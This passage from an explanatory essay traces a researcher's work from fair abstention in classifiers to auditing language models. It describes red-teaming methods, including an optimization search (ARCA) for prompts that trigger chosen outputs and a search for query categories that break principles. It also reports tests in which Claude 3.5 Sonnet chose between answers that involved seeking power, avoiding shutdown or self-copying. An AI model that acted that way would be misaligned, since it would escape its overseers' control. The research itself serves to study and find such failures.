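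Proposition 1 of the paper states that this holds at every threshold when the margin distribution is symmetric and left-log-concave, meaning that the logarithm of $F$ is concave everywhere to the left of the mean. Such distributions include normal and uniform distributions, as well as even mixtures of two normal distributions with the same variance, even if the mixture has two peaks. For all of these, accuracy rises steadily with the threshold if full-coverage accuracy is at least 50%, and falls steadily if it is lower. This is consistent with the CelebA results, where the model classified most photographs correctly but misclassified most blond men.

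Normal distributions with a variance of 1 show the effect in numbers.

| Mean margin | Accuracy at $\tau=0$ | Accuracy at $\tau=1$ | Coverage at $\tau=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 96% | 52% |
| 0.25 | 60% | 68% | 33% |
| −0.5 | 31% | 18% | 38% |

In the first row, half of the examples have a margin above 1 and 2.3% have a margin below −1, so accuracy at $\tau=1$ is 0.5/0.523, or 96%. Accuracy for the group with a mean margin of −0.5 starts below 50% and falls further. The group with a mean margin of 0.25 improves by 8 points, but the first group improves by 12, and the gap between them widens from 24 points to 27. If these two groups were equal in size and made up the whole population, the group-agnostic reference would give them accuracies of 92% and 77%, a gap of 15 points.

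Proposition 3 gives a condition that the worst group must meet to do at least as well as the reference at every threshold, when its full-coverage accuracy is above 50%. Examples with margins near zero are the first that the model gives up. The worst group has more errors to lose, so it needs more examples near zero than the other groups have, in proportion to its higher error rate:

$$\frac{f_{\text{wg}}(0)}{f_{\text{others}}(0)} \ge \frac{1-A_{\text{wg}}(0)}{1-A_{\text{others}}(0)}$$

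Here "wg" stands for the worst group. In the example, the group with a mean of 0.25 has 2.5 times the first group's error rate but only 1.6 times its density at zero, so it fails the test. The condition is necessary but not sufficient for success. Jones and colleagues simulated pairs of normal distributions with many means and variances, and found that the worst group fell short of the reference in most of them.

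Whether the worst group can outperform the reference depends on the shape of the margin distributions as well as their position. If the worst group's distribution is a shifted copy of everyone else's and both are log-concave, the worst group can never outperform the reference. CheXpert-device comes close to this case. If the distributions also differ in spread, the worst group can outperform the reference only if its margins are less spread out than everyone else's, and on Waterbirds they were more spread out.

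The theory doesn't explain every curve. On Waterbirds and CheXpert-device, worst-group accuracy first rose and then fell as coverage dropped. In both datasets, the worst group had full-coverage accuracy above 50%, but its margins had a longer left tail, among the confident mistakes. A further proposition extends the rising case to distributions with a longer right tail, so it doesn't cover these two datasets. The analysis also starts from the margins and doesn't explain which kinds of data or training produce them.

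### Equal accuracy before abstention

Large gaps at full coverage make the condition harder to meet, so Jones and colleagues tried to close them first. They retrained the models with group DRO, which minimizes the loss of the group with the highest loss, and then let them abstain. The gaps at full coverage were much smaller, and worst-group accuracy now rose as coverage fell on all five datasets. It roughly matched the reference, falling slightly short on Waterbirds and CheXpert-device.

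Two of the other groups, both in MultiNLI, were exceptions. They lost accuracy when overall coverage fell to about 20%, but by then the model was answering fewer than 1% of the examples in each. Jones and colleagues read the 20 examples from these groups on which the model was most confident and found that 17 had wrong labels.

Equal accuracy at full coverage doesn't guarantee that abstention is fair, because two groups with the same accuracy can have very different margin distributions. Group DRO also made these distributions similar in experiments, but the theory didn't guarantee this. The Stanford AI Lab post calls group DRO "far from a perfect fix" because it needs group labels for training.

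A later experiment on the same source of comments had the opposite result. In *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, Surana (2026) found that abstention reduced the average error rate after standard training, from 5.35% to 0.75% when the model answered 70% of comments. After group DRO, the error rate rose as the model abstained more. The two studies differ in several ways.

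| | Jones and colleagues | Surana |
|---|---|---|
| Model | BERT | DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT |
| Training comments | 269,038 | 160,000 |
| Groups | Toxicity and any mention of Christianity | Toxicity and the first identity mentioned, if any |
| Group DRO training | Kept the epoch with the best worst-group accuracy | Comments with no identity held 83% of the group weight |
| Gaps at full coverage after group DRO | Much smaller | Largest gap went from 19.9 to 20.5 points |

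The last two rows matter most. Group DRO is meant to shift weight toward the groups with the highest loss, but in Surana's run most of the weight stayed on comments that mention no identity, which had the lowest error rate. The largest accuracy gap didn't shrink, so the experiment doesn't test whether abstention treats groups evenly once their accuracies are equal. It does show that group DRO can fail to equalize accuracies, and that a developer should check them before adding abstention.

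Surana attributes the failure to poor calibration, meaning that the model's probabilities didn't match how often it was right. That can't be the whole explanation, because a model can be overconfident throughout and still rank its answers in the right order. The model's confident mistakes explain the failure better. After group DRO, 3.3% of the harmless comments that mention white people received a toxicity probability above 0.99, compared with none after standard training. These errors, such as the one on "His skin is white like the Clintons," are too confident for any reasonable threshold to remove.

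The two studies agree on standard models. When Surana's standard model classified 80% of comments, the gap in error rates between comments that mention Muslims and comments that mention no identity shrank from 9.3 points to 0.8. For comments that mention white people, the gap shrank only from 19.9 points to 13.5, and their error rate stayed at 14% or more at every level of coverage with all three of Surana's training methods. Only 276 test comments mentioned white people, so the exact figures for this group are uncertain.

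### Better confidence scores

Another approach is to change what the model learns, so that its confidence means the same thing in every group. Lee, Bu and colleagues (2021), in *Fair Selective Classification Via Sufficiency*, proposed this soon after the abstention paper appeared. Their criterion, sufficiency, applies to the features $\Phi(X)$ that a model extracts from an input. With $Y$ as the label and $D$ as the group, it requires

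$$Y \perp D \mid \Phi(X)$$

Sufficiency means that once the features are known, group membership gives no further information about the label. The criterion fails if, for example, patients with the same features have an effusion 90% of the time in one group and 60% of the time in another. Lee and colleagues proved that under sufficiency abstention improves performance in every group, and they added a penalty to training that pushes models toward it. They reported that the penalty worked on four datasets, including versions of CelebA, CivilComments and CheXpert. *Selective Regression Under Fairness Criteria* (2021) similarly proves that, for models that predict a number, each group's average squared error falls steadily under sufficiency as the model abstains more. Neither result guarantees that gaps between groups will close, because groups can improve at different rates.

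Recalibrating a finished model is unlikely to be enough. In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) split the gap between a real selective classifier and a perfect one into five sources of error, one of which is ranking answers in the wrong order. The usual calibration methods stretch or compress all confidence scores together, which rarely changes their order or which examples the model drops. Adjusting each group separately would still leave the order within each group intact, so among blond men in CelebA, the model would still be most confident about its mistakes. Rabanser and Papernot found that only methods that use more information about each input meaningfully improved the ranking.

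### Equal accuracy and equal coverage

All of these results concern accuracy on the examples that a model answers. A group can have high accuracy because the model answers very few of its examples. In the example with normal distributions, the group with a mean of 0.25 gets fewer and less accurate answers than the first group, with 33% coverage against 52%. Jones and colleagues left the fairness of unequal coverage and the downsides of abstaining to future work.

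A model can easily cover all groups equally by abstaining at random, but this gains no accuracy. Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026), in *The Margin Knows the Background*, proved that coverage is equal at every threshold only if the confidence score is statistically independent of the group. If one group has more hard cases, a score that detects hard cases will usually depend on the group.

They then measured both kinds of gap in three vision-language models, including OpenAI's CLIP, which classify a picture by comparing it with written descriptions. They used the models without further training. One score was the top class's lead over the runner-up. With this score and a threshold meant to answer 80% of Waterbirds images, the least-covered group's coverage was 13 to 22 points below the overall figure. With CLIP, the worst group's error rate was 28.1%, compared with 22.7% under the group-agnostic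 reference, so the problem Jones and colleagues found also occurs in models that were not trained on Waterbirds.

Using the top class's raw score instead cut the coverage gaps to between 4 and 6 points and raised the overall error rate by about 2 points. But on NICO++, a dataset of everyday objects in different settings, the same change affected the coverage gaps much less and raised the error rate in the worst setting by 5.4 to 6.6 points. For CLIP, adding random noise to the first score would have done at least as well on both coverage and overall error. The groups in both datasets are backgrounds and settings, so these results don't measure how the models treat groups of people.

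Developers can also set a separate threshold for each group to keep its error rate under a fixed limit. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, tried this on multiple-choice questions grouped by subject and difficulty. With a single threshold for all groups, error rates exceeded the limit in up to 47% of trials after the mix of groups changed. Separate thresholds reduced this to zero for two of the three language models on one benchmark, but the share of questions the models answered fell by 22 to 37 percentage points. On a harder benchmark, one of those two models answered no questions. The method does not equalize the share of questions answered across groups.

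Coverage can fall even further when groups are small. In *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification* (2026), a threshold strict enough for every group cut guaranteed coverage from 62% to 2% in one test. Each group had few examples from which to estimate its error rate, and the hardest group determined the threshold for all. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) raises the related objection that abstaining on low confidence affects small subgroups most. Its alternative uses evidence from the larger groups that contain them, and abstains only when the evidence rules out every consistent prediction.

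Selective classifiers may abstain at similar rates across groups, and a difference in rates is not necessarily unfair. In *Knowing When to Defer* (2025), models predicted whether a student would answer a mathematics question correctly. When the models abstained on 20% of cases overall, their abstention rates were between 19% and 22% for girls, boys and students of unspecified gender. The rates were 15–18% for younger students and 22–29% for older ones, which the study attributes to the harder questions that older students get. That explanation is reasonable, but a similar appeal to difficulty could excuse a model that abstains more often on a group only because its training data had few examples of that group.

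Chatbots' refusals usually come from safety training rather than low confidence, though they can look like abstention. Refusal rates also differ between groups. *VISTA* (2026) reports that the vision-language model Qwen2-VL refused to describe 50.8% of the Asian people it was shown and 35.4% of the Black people, although four of the six models tested refused at most 2.2% in any group. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that language models refused more often when a request concerned groups such as Muslims, Jews or transgender people. Some of these differences come from the test questions. *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) notes that some groups appear more often in toxic prompts. After adjusting for this, it found gaps of up to about 1% in one model and 2% in another.

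How much abstention harms a person depends on what happens next. In *Unequal Uncertainty*, Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) consider a lender that uses a model to assess loan applications and passes uncertain cases to staff. Applicants from groups with little data would more often face a slower decision that depends on the individual loan officer, even if they were as creditworthy as others. Sargeant and colleagues argue that this could be unlawful discrimination under the UK's Equality Act 2010. They think it is legally safer to show staff every prediction and flag the uncertain ones. However, people often rely too much on a model's advice, and it is uncertain whether the flags would improve decisions.

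## From the Stanford papers to auditing language models

After Stanford, Jones turned to auditing, or searching trained models for failures that ordinary test sets do not reveal. Jacob Steinhardt advised his PhD at Berkeley. The Future of Life Institute lists Jones among its 2022 fellows, for research on the robustness of future machine learning systems. By February 2025 he was publishing from Anthropic.

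He had also moved from studying classifiers to studying language models. A classifier's errors are easy to count because it chooses among a few labels, whereas a language model writes text or code and can make the same mistake in thousands of wordings.

### From measuring errors to searching for them

In *Capturing Failures of Large Language Models via Human Cognitive Biases*, Jones and Steinhardt (2022) studied what kinds of errors these models make, as well as how often. They borrowed a method from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who wrote questions designed to expose particular irrational habits in people. Jones and Steinhardt guessed at a habit a model might have and altered prompts in a way that should trigger it without changing the task. They then checked whether accuracy fell and whether the wrong answers showed signs of the habit.

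In one experiment, they gave Codex, an OpenAI model that writes code, 164 programming problems. Before each problem they placed an unrelated function containing a useless line, such as one that only raises an error. Codex solved 32.9% of the original problems but only 2.4% to 10.6% of the altered ones, depending on the line. On average, it copied the useless line into 81% of its answers.

Some errors do much more harm than others. Jones and Steinhardt asked Codex to write code that would delete every file that imports all the software packages on a list. When the list had one or two packages, Codex was right on 90% of prompts. When it had three or more, at least 80% of Codex's programs would have deleted files they should have kept, often any file that imported even one of the packages.

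These tests depend on a person guessing what will go wrong. Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023), in *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*, replaced part of the guesswork with a search. The auditor writes a score $\phi(x,o)$ for a prompt $x$ and an output $o$, which might be high when the prompt is in French and the output is in English. The search then tries to solve

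$$\max_{x,\,o}\ \phi(x,o) \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x)=o$$

where $f(x)$ is the text the model produces when it always picks the most probable next token (a word or piece of a word). The constraint excludes outputs that the model wouldn't produce. The problem is hard because text can't change in small steps and very few prompts lead to the behavior. Their algorithm, ARCA, revises the prompt and the output together, one token at a time.

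They tested it by looking for prompts that made GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, name each of the 100 US senators. ARCA succeeded 72% of the time, compared with 58% for AutoPrompt, an earlier method. Some of the prompts revealed outdated knowledge. For example, GPT-2 completed "Florida governor" with "Rick Scott", who had left that office.

A search of this kind can exploit a badly chosen score. When Jones and colleagues used a neural network to score toxicity, the search found non-toxic text that the network rated as toxic, so they switched to a cruder score that adds up the toxicity of individual tokens.

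ARCA can also miss failures that exist. In another test, the required outputs were toxic phrases from CivilComments, a dataset that the abstention paper had also used. Jones and colleagues looked at the three-token phrases that at least one run of any method had gotten GPT-2 to produce. ARCA found a prompt for these in 58% of its runs and missed a known failure in the other 42%. Nobody knows how many more failures all the methods missed. HotFlip could also miss failures when it was used to test typo defenses.

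### Failures that users are likely to meet

Many of the prompts ARCA found were gibberish that no user would type. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) asked how a developer can predict failures in actual use. A test set may contain a thousand queries, while a popular model answers billions a day.

Their method relies on the elicitation probability of a query, which is the chance that the model's answer to it shows some unwanted behavior. If $M(x)$ is the distribution of the model's answers to query $x$, and $B(o)=1$ when answer $o$ shows the behavior, then

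$$p(x) = \mathbb{P}_{o\sim M(x)}\,[B(o)=1]$$

A single harmless answer shows only that $p(x)$ is below 1. Sampling many answers, or reading the probabilities the model assigns to them, can distinguish a query with a one-in-a-thousand risk from one with a one-in-a-billion risk.

Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that only the riskiest $1/n$ of queries reach, which is roughly the highest value to expect among $n$ queries. Jones and colleagues found that for large $n$ it often follows a power law:

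$$-\log Q(n) \approx A\,n^{-c}$$

They estimate the positive constants $A$ and $c$ from the ten riskiest queries in the test set. Each tenfold increase in the number of queries then divides $-\log Q(n)$ by the same factor. Suppose the highest expected risk is $10^{-8}$ among 100 queries and $10^{-4}$ among 1,000. The exponent halves with each tenfold increase, so the forecast is $10^{-2}$ for 10,000 queries and $10^{-1}$ for 100,000. A developer who tested 1,000 queries once each would probably see no failures.

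To test the forecasts on misaligned actions, they wrote 100,000 system prompts, the instructions that adapt a model to a job such as sales or medicine. Under each one, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered questions with two options, one of which involved seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. They used 100 to 1,000 system prompts to forecast the highest probability of a misaligned answer among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the queries instead of only the riskiest ones.

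Forecasts are most useful when no system prompt in the test set has made the misaligned answer the more likely one. In those cases the new method had a much smaller advantage, with an error of 0.14 against 0.18. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a summary for general readers, gives the first pair of figures but not these. The method also assumes that later queries come from the same distribution as the tested ones, which may not hold when people find new uses for a model.

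A forecast doesn't tell a developer which users will run into the failure. Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, with Jones as last author, searched for whole categories of queries that lead to bad answers. They describe a category in plain sentences, such as "The query is in Chinese. The query asks about family roles." One model proposes categories and another writes realistic queries for each, both trained on data from 1.4 million public queries. The score of a category $c$ is an average over $k=16$ of its queries:

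$$R(c) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} r(x_i, y_i)$$

Here $r(x_i,y_i)$ measures how badly the response $y_i$ to query $x_i$ breaks a principle, such as a rule against sexism. Rahn and colleagues used twelve principles and two search methods. One method trains the first model by reinforcement learning to propose categories with higher scores. The other repeatedly prompts a language model to identify what the worst queries so far have in common. With 102,400 queries per search, both methods found categories with higher scores than random sampling did in every comparison.

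Many of the queries look innocent. When asked in Chinese for a timeline of technology over the coming centuries, Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, often predicted that AI would rule or wipe out humanity. Other results are more debatable. Claude Sonnet 4 broke a rule against claiming a life history when it recalled a childhood in China in chatty Chinese essays about the Spring Festival. Someone who asks for such an essay may well expect a fictional narrator.

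### What carried over and what changed

The table compares the two Stanford papers with the four later ones.

| Work | What it covers | Worst case | What a good result shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust encodings, 2020 | Typos within fixed rules | Any typo that causes an error | No typo within the rules can cause an error |
| Selective classification, 2020 | Groups defined in advance | The group with the lowest accuracy | Abstention works in those groups |
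| Cognitive biases, 2022 | Prompts altered in a few chosen ways | None, only averages | The model usually resists those changes |
| Discrete optimization, 2023 | All prompts and outputs of set lengths | The pair with the highest score | The search found no failure |
| Forecasting, 2025 | Queries from one distribution | The riskiest of $n$ queries | Risk is low if the trend and the distribution hold |
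| Abstractive red-teaming, 2026 | Categories described in words | The category with the worst average | The search found no bad category |

Most of this work deals with the worst case, although the 2022 experiments measured average accuracy after a fixed kind of change. The link is clearest between RobEn and the 2023 paper. Robust accuracy depends on the most harmful version of a sentence, and the 2023 method searches for the most harmful prompt of a given length. That method for auditing language models, ARCA, also builds on the approximation behind HotFlip, a technique for attacking text classifiers.

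By 2025, however, Jones's work defined the worst case differently. A single harmful typo counts against RobEn, no matter how unlikely anyone is to type it. The forecasting paper considers the worst query likely to appear among $n$. In it, Jones and colleagues object that optimization can find failures "too rare to ever come up in practice". This change is reasonable for a developer worried about ordinary users, but it gives up protection against an adversary who deliberately looks for rare failures.

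Distrust of averages is a stronger link. In the abstention paper, Jones and colleagues called the growing gap between groups an "insidious failure mode" because average accuracy usually improves as the gap grows. An average can also hide rare failures. If each of 100,000 queries has a one in 100,000 chance of causing a disaster, the average risk looks negligible, but the chance of at least one disaster is 63%.

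The 2026 work also uses mathematics much like the abstention paper's. Group DRO focuses on the group with the highest average loss, and Rahn and colleagues search for the category with the worst average score. In their March 2026 summary, they suspect that some of the failures come from spurious correlations that models learn late in training, which would make these failures similar to the chest-drain shortcut.

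But the abstention paper took its groups as given, while the 2026 work searches for them, so a developer doesn't have to define them first. The search still needs principles to check and a model to judge violations. Unlike group DRO, the method only finds problems, and Rahn and colleagues leave fixing them to future work.

Auditing differs most from the Stanford work in what it can guarantee. RobEn is a defense, and Jones and colleagues could compute its robust accuracy exactly. An audit leaves the model unchanged and searches a space far too large to check exhaustively. In 2023, Jones and colleagues wrote that they had not solved the problem of certifying that a model lacks a given failure. Failure is also harder to define in an audit. A classifier fails when it gives the wrong label, but an auditor has to write a score for bad behavior, and the toxicity experiment showed how such a score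 can go wrong.

Like RobEn, auditing covers only the attack surface someone chose. In the forecasting paper, Jones and colleagues warn that optimizers miss behaviors when they search "the wrong attack surface".

### A personal line of work or a shared one

None of the four later papers, published from 2022 to 2026, cites either Stanford paper, though each of the last three cites the one before it. Jones doesn't explain the connection in any of them, and his fellowship biography mentions his Stanford degrees but not the two papers. The idea that the early work led to the later work is therefore an interpretation.

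The 2023 paper considers filtering out bad outputs as an alternative to auditing, and warns that filters can wrongly block harmless text and so "disproportionately harm subgroups". This is close to the concern about abstention, but the paper supports it with work by Albert Xu and co-authors on detoxifying language models rather than citing the abstention paper. In the 2022 paper, Jones and Steinhardt cite research closer to Jones's Stanford work. They compare the failures of language models with those of classifiers that rely on irrelevant information, and cite the group DRO paper by Sagawa and colleagues.

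Aditi Raghunathan also worked on both RobEn and the 2023 paper, and commented on the 2022 paper before publication. But shared colleagues also support a rival explanation for the continuity, that these concerns were common in the groups Jones joined. Liang's group had published on certified robustness and worst-group accuracy before Jones's two papers appeared. The 2022 paper credits Steinhardt with the idea of using a well-understood system, here the human mind, to predict how AI systems will fail.

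The best evidence for the rival explanation is *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, a 2025 paper that Rahn and colleagues cite. It is also about automated searches for prompts that bring out particular behaviors. Liang and Steinhardt co-wrote it, but Jones did not.

Jones kept working on the subject at Anthropic. Neither Liang nor Steinhardt co-authored the 2025 and 2026 papers, but Ethan Perez co-authored the 2025 one. Perez had led early work on using one language model to find failures in another, which in 2023 Jones and his co-authors had called the closest work to their own.

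Considering only four papers also makes Jones's research seem more continuous than it was. The dblp list includes work on teaching language models to hallucinate less, on feedback loops that lead models to game their objectives, and on removing capabilities from models, all of which have less in common with his early work on typos and abstention.

Both explanations could be true, since a student who already cared about worst-case failures would have had good reason to join groups that studied them.
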